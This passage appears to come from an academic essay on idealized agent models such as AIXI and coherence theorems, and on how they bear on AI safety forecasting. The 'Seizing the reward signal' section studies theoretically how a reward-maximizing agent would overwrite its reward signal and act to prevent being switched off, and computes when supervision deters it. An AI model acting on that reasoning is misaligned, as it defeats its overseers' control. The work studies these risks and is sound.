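If a supervisor pressed a reward button whenever AIXI made diamonds, AIXI would pursue the button presses, and it could earn just as many by fooling the supervisor with a convincing picture of diamonds. To pursue diamonds themselves, an agent would have to examine the contents of each of its hypotheses and estimate how much diamond the hypothetical world contains. AIXI runs each hypothesis only to predict its observations and rewards, and the hypothesis may be any program, with nothing in it that anyone could recognize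 as a carbon atom. The diamond-maker also has to keep its goal when its understanding of physics changes. If it first thinks of diamond as made of atoms, and then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it needs some way to recognize diamond in the new description.

Soares was explicit that the aim of such work is "not to run the resulting algorithms". Deep Blue didn't compute the full game tree, and he noted that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. A solution in principle gives people a set of concepts, as it gave chess programmers the game tree. His best analogy is probability theory, which helps engineers work out when a program that deals with uncertainty will succeed and how it may fail, even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. He added that DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was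 the right time to start work on general AI.

A solution in principle involves no claim about existing systems, but Soares did make a prediction about the method. He expected it to produce tools that would be useful whatever design the first very intelligent machines had. That prediction could be false even if every theorem is correct.

### How the method can fail

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this kind of work unbounded analysis. He singles out AIXI as the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power. Before AIXI, people who worried that an AI might have the wrong values had no fully specified agent to use as an example. But he admits the method has standard pitfalls. Nobody can run the programs, so mistakes that a test would have exposed may go unnoticed, and the results may not carry over to realistic systems.

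Requiring a program, even one that would need an impossibly large computer, is supposed to impose some discipline. Suppose someone proposes that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and writes ideal goodness as a Greek letter. Anyone who tries to write the program will get stuck at the function that computes ideal goodness, even though the notation makes the paper look rigorous. Shannon's search passes this test because a computer could carry out each of its steps.

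A proposal can pass the test and still be useless if its assumptions remove the confusing part of the problem. MIRI wanted to understand how an agent could build a successor at least as capable as itself and still be justified in trusting it to pursue the same goals. Having the agent simulate the successor exactly works only for weaker successors, because the agent must be larger than the successor it simulates. It also removes the difficulty that interested the researchers, which was how an agent can reason about a mind whose actions it can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky suggests that a paper that was too easy to write is a warning sign. He recommends saying which part of the problem went missing and requiring the next solution to include it.

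Theorists can also hide the difficulty in a residual term. An AIXI-like agent doesn't understand that an anvil could destroy its computer. To repair this, someone might write the value of an act as

$$V(a)=V_{\text{outside}}(a)+R(a),$$

where $V_{\text{outside}}$ is the value of the act's effects on the outside world and $R$ is the value of its effects on the agent's own hardware and thinking. The equation is true by definition, and it is no help at all until someone explains how to compute $R$. The original AIXI was at least a complete program for an idealized machine, and the repaired version isn't.

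By these standards, AIXI solves one problem in principle, which is how to maximize reward from behind a Cartesian boundary. The boundary is a fair simplification for studying how to learn in an unknown environment, but not for studying whether a machine would tamper with its own reward channel.

### Whether chess was a good guide

Chess suits Soares's argument unusually well. Its rules specify which moves are legal and who has won, so Shannon could define perfect play long before anyone could build a strong program. Nobody has rules like that for holding a conversation or running an office. Yet engineers built language models that do a good deal of both by training large networks on large amounts of text, without first having a theory of how such programs should work, so it's reasonable to ask what a solution in principle would have added.

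Soares's own scheme contains a partial reply. He counted conversation among the problems that we could already solve in principle if something scored the answers. In a footnote he described deep learning as a powerful way of solving problems that we knew how to brute-force but that had been wildly intractable. Training a language model fits this description rather well, since it scores the model's predictions of the next word. So the success of language models doesn't refute his division of the problems, nor does it show that anyone can solve those in his second group, which lack a trustworthy score.

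Some readers of the essay thought unlimited computing power was a poor starting point even for those problems. Jacob Cannell compared modern AI to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge a technique by trying it out. He gave the example of games that simulate an infinite world by computing only the part the player can see, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the world. Someone who assumed unlimited computing power from the start would have no reason to look for that trick.

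Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact solutions either, and that a programmer with too much computing power can always leave some of it unused. Another reader pointed out that the assumption can still direct people's attention to the wrong question. AIXI has enough computing power to work everything out from one lowest-level model of the world, so it is natural to ask what happens to the goal of making diamonds when that model turns out not to contain carbon atoms. A system with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them. Its designers would need to align the models, so that "carbon" in one corresponded to the right arrangement of particles in another. The reader thought ordinary AI researchers would have to solve this problem anyway, and would probably do so by experiment.

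A third reader proposed starting from agents with strictly finite resources and treating the infinite case as a limit. This approach might yield theorems about how safety changes as an agent's resources grow. For example, one might prove that a certain design becomes less sure of its values, and therefore more cautious, at a known rate as it gains computing power. Such theorems would avoid the trouble with limits that Norton describes because they would be about finite agents from the start.

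In a further reply to Cannell, Soares gave the example of expert systems, the hand-written rules that AI researchers built in the 1970s. He argued that their builders would have been wrong to say that the world is messy and only complicated rules of thumb would ever work, because Judea Pearl and others developed graphical models of probability, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others expert systems survived until neural networks began to replace them.

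Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected her to be able to explain the algorithm and show how it leads the system to discover general relativity. He recognized that a critic might instead expect her to say it was "just a big neural net" that she had trained for a long time. The critic's answer is closer to what developers of language models can say today. They can explain the training algorithm in detail, but they only partly understand the resulting world model.

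That counts against the idea that capable AI had to wait for a solution in principle. It is much weaker evidence against Soares's main concern, that people would build powerful systems without understanding why they work. If anything, they have now done so. But it doesn't follow that the theory he wanted would help with trained systems. Chess programmers got from Shannon's search to Deep Blue by cutting the search down and adding better ways to score positions, and they could compare each practical program with the ideal. No similar steps lead from AIXI to a language model. Even if a mathematician found a way to build world models in which an agent could always locate the diamond, developers would still have to find such a model inside a trained network, or find a way to train a network that has one.

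### Using several agent models at once

Researchers could keep AIXI for some purposes and use other models for the rest, which is what Weisberg calls multiple-models idealization. The other models include the expected-utility maximizer; the active predictor, which values information directly; Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, which is part of its own world; and Ngo's coalition of subagents.

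Two recent papers add agents that differ from AIXI in what they know. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats an AI system as an agent with a misspecified model of the world, and concludes that such a model can lead to stable flattery and deception. According to the paper, whether the agent deceives people depends on the structure of its possible beliefs, not on the size of the penalty for deception. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes a competent agent that acts optimally by its own world model, which observers don't know. The agent's past behaviour then only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, because different world models can make different acts optimal.

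These models contradict one another. Suppose a program can believe only that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 60% of the time, and the coin is fair. The 60% hypothesis fits the tosses better, so the program becomes more confident in it as it sees more tosses. It will pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, because it expects to gain 5 cents, but it will lose an average of 5 cents for each ticket it buys, for as long as it plays. AIXI can't get stuck with a false belief like this, because its hypotheses allow for a fair coin. A real system therefore can't match both agents on this point.

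Nobody seems to have defended these models as a set. *Epistemic Traps* presents its agent as a replacement, since it claims to refute the assumption of a perfect world model and calls for a "paradigm shift". Levine's survey describes several models side by side, but that is not an argument for keeping them all. A defence would specify what each model is for and which one to trust when they disagree. Weather forecasters can use conflicting models responsibly because they soon learn how accurate each one was. Researchers who forecast the behaviour of future AI systems wait much longer, and in the meantime they can easily pick whichever model supports what they already believe.

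Models with conflicting assumptions can also support one another when they lead to similar results. Rice quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that such results depend relatively little on the details of any one model. Philosophers who study economic models have used this idea to argue that self-interest isn't important to a model's explanation if economists can replace it with another motive and get the same result. The same reasoning could apply to agents. If an agent with incurably false beliefs, a coalition of subagents and AIXI all turned out to protect their access to computing power, then neither accurate beliefs nor a single goal would be needed to produce that behaviour. This would provide some of the evidence that the minimal-model reading requires, but not all of it, because the three models might still share an assumption that trained systems violate, such as that agents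 choose every act by comparing its consequences.

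## One formal result, several conclusions: three worked cases

The longest-running dispute over a formal result in AI safety is about whether coherence theorems show that advanced systems will choose actions by comparing their consequences. Researchers have had similar disputes over two results about agents like AIXI, one on agents that can overwrite their own reward signal and the other on AIXI's starting beliefs. In each case hardly anyone questions the proofs, which are short enough to illustrate with a few numbers.

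### Coherence and the money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap anything it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 each time. It now holds A again and has 7 left. Each further cycle costs it another 3, so it has 1 left after the third cycle.

This simple pump fails against an agent that looks ahead. Such an agent would see that the second and third trades lead back to A with less money, so it would accept C and stop there. Philosophers have designed pumps that also work on agents with foresight, but these need further assumptions.

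The obvious moral is that a competent agent must maximize some utility function. But the trader's victim already does. Take any policy $\pi$, however foolish, and give each complete history $h$ of the agent's life the utility

$$u_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible, so $\pi$ maximizes expected utility. If $\pi$ is the policy of accepting every trade, an agent that spends its last coin going round the circle of trades still gets the maximum utility.

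The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize expected utility, and neither has a goal in any ordinary sense. Shah concluded that an agent's intelligence alone does not imply that it will pursue goals, and that the inference also requires some empirical facts about how people build agents.

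Shah's version awards 1 for each step at which the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and one reader noticed that this needs a small correction. Suppose the robot twitches for 10 steps and then breaks, which scores 10. If it stopped once, at step 3, to repair itself, it could twitch for 99 steps out of 100 and score 99. This gives the robot a reason to maintain itself, which real twitching robots don't have. The function $u_\pi$ avoids the problem because a single departure from $\pi$ forfeits the whole reward. It's a little alarming that such a small change in scoring can create or remove a reason to survive.

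How much the theorem constrains behaviour therefore depends on what the agent assigns utility to. If the agent cares only about which item it ends up with, the cycle would require $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$, which is impossible. If it can care about whole histories, the theorem rules out no behaviour. Shah thinks utilities over snapshots of the world leave out some things that matter, such as whether someone kept a promise, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would take that form.

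The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety writers often cite theorems as proof that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley found that none of the cited theorems establishes this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can sell an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

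Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent might prefer neither a Fabergé egg to its long-lost wedding album nor the album to the egg. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. No utility function on these items can represent them, because the album would need the same utility as both the plain egg and the egg with a dollar, yet the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the plain egg.

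There is a money pump for such an agent too. The agent first chooses between taking the egg with a dollar and moving on to a second choice, between the album and the plain egg. Its preferences allow it to move on and then take the plain egg, which leaves it a dollar worse off than it could have been. But they don't require it to do this. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and so take the album if it moves on. Thornley proves that this rule protects the agent from every pump of this type without ever requiring it to act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

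He adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms, which are among the most careful in the literature, all assume completeness. Without that assumption, the pump for A, B and C at most rules out cyclic preferences. An agent without cyclic preferences can still violate transitivity if it prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C.

Shah's claim that every agent maximizes some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents can't be represented that way, because they have different functions in mind. Shah constructs a function that fits everything an agent does over its whole life, whereas Thornley wants one that fits its preferences among eggs and albums.

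Critics have replied to both. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said that the theorems plainly exist, and that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness. Another thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) called Shah's argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. A reviewer of Shah's essay thought Shah had refuted something Yudkowsky never claimed. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that *if* an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right model of it. Shah answered that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not anyone intended it.

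The most useful reply accepts that coherence does not entail goal-directed behaviour and looks for a weaker connection. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence makes such behaviour more probable. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise grants Shah's point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but allows for some pressure towards coherence. That pressure can only act on an agent that already cares about outcomes to some extent. The twitching robot, for example, loses nothing it wants by twitching, so it has no reason to change.

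Training might supply the missing concern for outcomes. In an exchange after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a defender of the original argument pointed out that reinforcement learning grades agents on how things turn out. If the grade were the money left at the end, an agent that went once round the circle would score 3 less than one that refused every trade, and training would soon eliminate its tendency to make circular trades. Another participant replied that this is a good argument, but one based on training rather than coherence. The full case needs one premise explaining why outcomes matter to the agent, and another stating what a very competent agent with such concerns would do. The second participant expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but said that no theorem proves they must. He thought that this left an important opening for technical safety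 research.

As a normative standard, the money pump needs none of this. The agent loses money and gains nothing, which is a reason for it to change regardless of what we observe in language models. Someone who offers the result as an approximate description has to find out whether a particular system has cyclic preferences among outcomes and would pay to go round the cycle. Evidence for the limiting-case reading would be cycles that become rarer as training continues, together with a reason to think that training penalizes the ones that remain. A defender of the minimal-model reading must add caring about outcomes as a second factor, because even the twitching robot is consistent. Finally, designers looking for a solution in principle learn that a single numerical scale is enough to express any goal that satisfies the axioms.

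Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive the expected-utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities, which goes further than any of these readings allows. According to Thornley, he overlooked both completeness and continuity. Shah overreached less, and in the other direction, when he suggested avoiding the familiar dangers by building systems that maximize utility only in the empty sense. The theorem permits such systems but gives no reason to think they would be useful. Shah has since said that people will probably build goal-directed agents, though he still doesn't think the theorem is the reason.

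### Seizing the reward signal

Unlike the agents in the coherence theorems, AIXI has a definite goal, which is to maximize the sum of its rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an agent patterned on AIXI would do if it could tamper with its reward signal. They assumed that the agent can change its own inputs however it likes, using what they call a delusion box. They also assumed that the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They call this second assumption mortality.

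Ring and Orseau compared agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions, or knowledge. Their first main result is that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, which means keeping its code intact. Their second is that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves completely as expected.

A cleaning robot that will run for 100 steps shows where the first result comes from. Cleaning gives it a reward of 0.6 per step, or 60 in total. Overwriting the reward signal takes one step, which gives no reward, but every later step then gives 1, for a total of 99. A robot that maximizes reward will therefore overwrite the signal. After that, the state of the room has no effect on its reward, which depends only on how long it keeps running. If someone plans to switch it off after step 50, preventing this would increase its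 total reward by 50.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box because it can't learn anything from a signal it writes itself. It gains one bit of information from each toss of a fair coin it watches in the world, but none from a row of heads it has fed into its own camera. That doesn't make the agent safe, since it might take apart something valuable to see how it works.

The robot's choice also depends on the risks. Suppose it isn't sure the overwriting will work. If failure merely wastes a step, it can go back to cleaning for the other 99, which earn 59.4. Trying then pays whenever the chance $c$ of success satisfies

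$$99c+59.4(1-c)>60,$$

or $c$ greater than about 1.5%. But if a failed attempt gets the robot switched off for good, it needs $99c>60$, a chance of about 61%. Good supervision can therefore deter a reward maximizer without changing its goal, at least until it becomes confident of success.

The same arithmetic makes sense of Hutter's guess that a robot with an AIXI brain would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would make it die early. If overwriting made the cleaning robot wear out before step 61, the robot would do better to keep cleaning. Ring and Orseau's agent faces no such side effect, so it can protect both its life and its delusion.

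Two claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that any agent that selects actions by predicted reward would seize the reward signal. This claim needs no evidence about trained systems, but it does require that the agent has a way to overwrite the signal, thinks the attempt is likely enough to work, and stands to gain more than it risks. The second claim is that trained systems will seize the signal. It requires the same conditions, plus evidence that training produces agents that choose by predicted reward. Turner denied that training does this by default. The system must also have a live signal to overwrite, which deployed language models typically lack.

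The vocabulary makes the two claims easy to confuse. *Delusion Box*, an encyclopedia-style page on the idea, says that a reinforcement-learning agent's utility depends purely on its inputs, and that it would therefore replace them with whatever indicates maximum reward. That is true of Ring and Orseau's agent by definition. But people also use "reinforcement-learning agent" for any system trained with reinforcement learning, and it would have to be shown that the definition fits those systems. The page notes that Yudkowsky had earlier argued, similarly, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

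People often compare seizing the signal to the 1950s experiments that gave "wireheading" its name, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains, sometimes instead of eating. The comparison is limited because the rats were learning by trial and error. A rat has to stumble on the lever and press it before the stimulation can strengthen the habit. The theorem is about a planner, since Ring and Orseau's agent can work out the benefit of seizing the signal without ever having tried it, and then seek it out.

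Several researchers have proposed changing the goal. Daniel Dewey argued that the problem goes away if the agent uses its current standards to judge any proposed change to how it evaluates outcomes. Bill Hibbard suggested a utility function that depends on the agent's model of its environment instead of its inputs. A robot with this function would judge how clean the room will be, and its model predicts that the room stays dirty if the signal is stuck at 1. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model, but observes that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

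Wyeth and Hutter (2025) made a more general repair in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extended AIXI to maximize any continuous utility function of its history of actions and percepts, and proved that an optimal policy exists for each. They were motivated partly by safety, because they think that maximizing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators chose. They also note that developers now train frontier systems mainly to predict text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part.

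The extension forced them to decide how to interpret hypotheses that stop producing observations. The missing probability could mean that the agent may die or just that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always gambling is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3, so the agent plays safe.

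Here, a history that ends earns nothing further. Other utility functions need a value for unfinished histories. Suppose a hypothesis gives a 50% chance of a future with utility 0.8 and makes no prediction about the rest. If the missing half means death, and the designer has given death a utility of 1, the total is 0.9. If the designer has given death a utility of 0, the total is 0.4. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat the missing half as complete ignorance. They handle this with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for incomplete probabilities, which in this example gives the missing half the worst possible utility. If that utility is 0, the total is again 0.4. An agent with a safe alternative worth 0.6 would therefore take the risk only when the total is 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

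Their work shows that an agent can learn the way AIXI does without maximizing reward. This doesn't solve the delusion box problem, because the new utilities still depend on the agent's actions and perceptions. A robot that values camera images of clean rooms can hold a photograph of one up to its camera. The new class of agents is also so broad that it includes some for which twitching is optimal, so knowing that a system maximizes *some* utility function of its history tells us no more here than it did in the argument over coherence.

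Seizing the signal is right by AIXI's own measure. Anyone who treats AIXI as a normative standard should take this as a reason to doubt the measure, since the people who built the robot wanted a clean room. On the solution-in-principle reading, the result supports the lesson of Soares's diamond-maker, that maximizing reward and getting a task done are different problems, even if no machine ever does what Ring and Orseau describe. A forecaster who reads the model as a limit needs evidence that systems increasingly choose by predicted reward as they become more capable. One who reads it as a minimal model needs evidence that agents still seize the signal when everything changes except planning, predicted reward and access to the signal. She also can't leave out the penalty for failure, given the thresholds of 1.5% and 61%.

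### A prior that keeps AIXI at home

AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice is harmless in the long run for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

Their main theorem concerns what they call a dogmatic prior. Start with any computable policy $\pi$, any acceptable set of weights, and any small number $\varepsilon$. Call the resulting weighted mixture of hypotheses $\xi$. There is then another acceptable mixture, $\xi'$, under which $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one for as long as the agent has followed $\pi$ and can expect, according to $\xi$, a value greater than $\varepsilon$ from continuing. Values here run from 0 to 1. The new mixture is

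$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\nu$ is a world that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts until the agent departs from $\pi$, and from then on gives it a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.

Suppose $\pi$ is the policy of staying in a room and pressing a button that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Outside the room, every step would give a reward of 1. The two parts of the mixture have weights 0.5 and 0.025, so the agent believes that leaving is 20 times as likely to lead to hell as not. It stays, because leaving is worth at most 1/21, or about 0.048, and staying is worth 0.1. Nothing that happens in the room can change this belief, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions there and the ratio remains 20 to 1. The agent would try the door only if its prospects in the room became very poor.

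Leike later proved a version of the theorem that avoids a possible technical objection, that $\nu$ imitates the agent's whole mixture of hypotheses. In this version, each hypothesis has a twin that behaves the same way while the agent follows $\pi$ but punishes every departure from it, and the twins have far more weight than the originals.

A second construction in the 2015 paper makes an agent with a fixed lifetime indifferent between all its possible actions. Take an agent that lives for one step and chooses between two buttons. On the new machine, each program begins with an extra bit that determines whether the machine swaps the buttons. Every hypothesis in which the left button gives a reward now has an equally long counterpart in which the right button does, so the agent values both buttons equally. For a lifetime of 100 steps, each program needs 100 such bits. Leike and Hutter admit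 that this is unnatural, since even the shortest program must have more bits than the agent's life has steps, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than planned.

Leike and Hutter showed that, under a suitable machine, AIXI can imitate any computable policy so closely that their expected rewards differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for *every* policy there is a machine on which AIXI follows it exactly. And if Legg and Hutter's intelligence score uses a different machine from AIXI's, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the minimum score. They wrote that this undermines all existing optimality properties of AIXI and makes it a "relative theory", though they thought it might still serve as a gold standard.

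Wyeth says people have viewed this as the end of the AIXI research programme, or at least as proof that AIXI isn't truly general. He calls the result natural. In his view, the choice of machine encodes some knowledge about the world, and an agent that expects disaster outside the door is sensible to stay inside. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its actions, and its owners can correct it by providing a suitable history as data instead of waiting for it to explore.

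This remedy works well in the example. The hypothesis $\nu$ allows only zero rewards after a departure, so one recorded trip through the door that earned a reward would eliminate it. But the owners would have to know which hypothesis to rule out. Another prior could favor a hypothesis in which departures carry no penalty during the first thousand steps but lead to hell after that, and no recording of those first thousand steps would count against it.

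A bad prior can arise even if nobody picks a perverse machine. Paul Christiano has argued that short programs may describe whole universes, some with inhabitants who want to influence anyone who predicts by AIXI's method, and that these programs could distort the method's predictions. Wyeth at first thought the argument weak, partly because nobody had proved a theorem. He now finds it plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a prior can prevent exploration.

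Those who gave up on AIXI were reasonable if they had accepted it as a standard for all agents, fixed by mathematics alone. A standard that ranks the same agent near the top on one machine and near the bottom on another can't settle which agent is more intelligent. The result is just as serious for the claim that Hutter's formula solves the problem of general intelligence in principle on "any reasonable U". The agent stays in the room even with unlimited computing power, so either the choice of machine is part of the problem or someone has to say which machines are reasonable.

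Wyeth's response makes sense if AIXI is a more modest standard, one for acting well given what one already believes. Expected-utility theory has always been a standard of this kind. It doesn't specify what to believe or want, and nobody considers it refuted because someone with terrible beliefs can get terrible results by following it. But Wyeth goes too far in calling AIXI's behaviour the best one can expect from a general agent. BayesExp would eventually leave the room whatever its prior, though it would do worse than AIXI if the door led to hell.

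This theorem is most damaging to the forecasters' position. Since every computable policy is close to what AIXI would do on some machine, "capable systems will become more like AIXI" rules out no behavior until someone specifies the machine. The claim has the same defect as "capable systems will maximize some utility function". When AIXI is used as an approximate description of a trained system, the relevant prior is whatever the system's training has led it to expect, and the theorem does not estimate how often that prior is dogmatic.

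| Reading | Cyclic preferences lose money | A reward maximizer seizes its signal | A bad prior prevents exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate description | Matters for a system that has cycles among outcomes and will pay to go round them. | Matters for a system that chooses by predicted reward and can reach the signal. | Matters for a system whose training makes untried actions look disastrous. |
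| Limiting case | Cycles should become rarer as training continues, if training penalizes them. | Seizure should become more common only if capable systems increasingly choose by predicted reward. | The limit is undefined until someone specifies the machine. |
| Minimal model | Consistency alone doesn't produce goal-directed behaviour; caring about outcomes must be in the model. | The model must include the penalty for a failed attempt. | The prior changes the behaviour, so the model can't leave it out. |
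| One of several incompatible models | Suits choices among fixed outcomes; agents with preferential gaps need another model. | Suits the study of reward channels; agents that value the state of the world need another model. | Suits the study of caution; BayesExp suits the study of exploration. |
| Normative standard | An agent with cycles does worse by its own preferences. | Seizing the signal is correct by AIXI's measure, which is a reason to doubt the measure. | The best agent depends on the prior, so there is no single ranking of agents. |
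| Solution in principle | One numerical scale can express any goal that satisfies the axioms. | Maximizing reward and completing a task are different problems. | AIXI is an incomplete solution until someone says which machines are suitable. |

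## What experiments on trained systems show under each reading

Researchers have begun to test whether particular language models have cyclic preferences and whether their mistakes serve a goal, questions that no theorem can settle. A result that refutes an ideal-agent model under one reading can be irrelevant under another, so it helps to work out in advance what evidence would bear on each reading.

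### What would count as evidence

An approximate description concerns a particular system, so one good measurement of that system can refute it. Suppose someone claims that a utility function predicts a certain chatbot's choices 90% of the time, and a careful new test gives 70%. The claim is false, even if every earlier chatbot scored lower and the next one scores higher.

Someone who treats the utility function as a limit needn't worry about the 70%. To test her reading, she needs scores from weaker and stronger systems, and even steady improvement may not be enough to support it. Suppose the share of cyclic preferences falls from 18% to 10%, then 6%, then 4% over four generations of models. The drops are 8, 4 and 2 points, and if they keep halving, the share will level off at 2% instead of approaching zero.

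A trend within one family of trained systems is weak evidence for the minimal-model reading, because the systems share an architecture and much of their training data, and either might produce the behaviour. The reading implies that such details make no difference. A researcher can test this by changing them while keeping the goal and the planning the same, for example by building a system with another architecture. If the behaviour disappears, the ideal-agent model left out something that matters.

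None of these results could refute a normative standard.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find utility functions in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked more than twenty language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually ran each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the first or second.

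To these answers they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between the two means, $d=\mu(x)-\mu(y)$, relative to their combined spread, $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks $x$ about 84% of the time.

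This could easily have failed, because the utilities belong to outcomes that the researchers listed in advance, and the fitted function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers to account for 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes. Shah's construction, by contrast, gives utility to whole histories, so it can fit any behaviour.

The fitted utility function predicted choices outside the data used to fit it, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles among three outcomes became rarer with scale and fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

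They also found that a simple linear formula applied to a model's internal activations could recover the utilities, more accurately in larger models. This is some evidence that the function matches the models' workings as well as their answers, though researchers can sometimes read information out of a network that the network doesn't use to choose.

Taken at face value, these results support both the descriptive and the limiting-case readings, at least for answers to questions about preferences. But the paper's 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a cycle rate just under 1% would still leave some 200,000 cycles. Their importance depends on whether anyone can find them and offer the right trades.

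When two options were close, GPT-4o often answered "A" regardless of their order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders makes the utility function fit better. But we can't tell from the averaged answers whether a model is indifferent or has one of Thornley's preferential gaps. To find out, one would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chose it in both orders.

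The paper also reports a trend away from the usual ideal. In larger models, hyperbolic discounting was a better fit for choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and exponential discounting was a worse one. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter divides the value of money $n$ months away by $1+0.1n$. She values $1,500 in 12 months at $682, so she takes $1,000 now. But if both payments are 60 months further off, she values them at $183 and $143, so she plans to wait for the $1,500. If she applies the same formula when the five years are up, she will change her mind. An exponential discounter never does this. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that a hyperbolic curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. The trend still matters for the expectation that capable systems will become consistent in every respect, although the models only answered questions about money and nobody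 observed them reversing a plan.

Finally, larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, agreement between different companies' models is poor evidence for a minimal model, because such a model leaves out training data, and the companies' data varied too little to test whether it matters.

### Whether the preferences hold up

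Critics have asked whether such preferences come from the model or from the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys meant to measure a language model's cultural values and found that the results have significant limitations and need systematic checks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting in which it is deployed.

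Mazeika and colleagues had done some checks of this kind on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and option labels, and placed questions after long stretches of software-engineering text. The rankings before and after these changes correlated strongly. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about countries. A list that runs from an asteroid impact to a fall in poverty can keep nearly the same order overall while several countries near the middle change places.

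Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original. For example, a ladder about free speech might run from a right to criticize the government in private to a right to do so anywhere. They kept 100 ladders after checking them with another language model.

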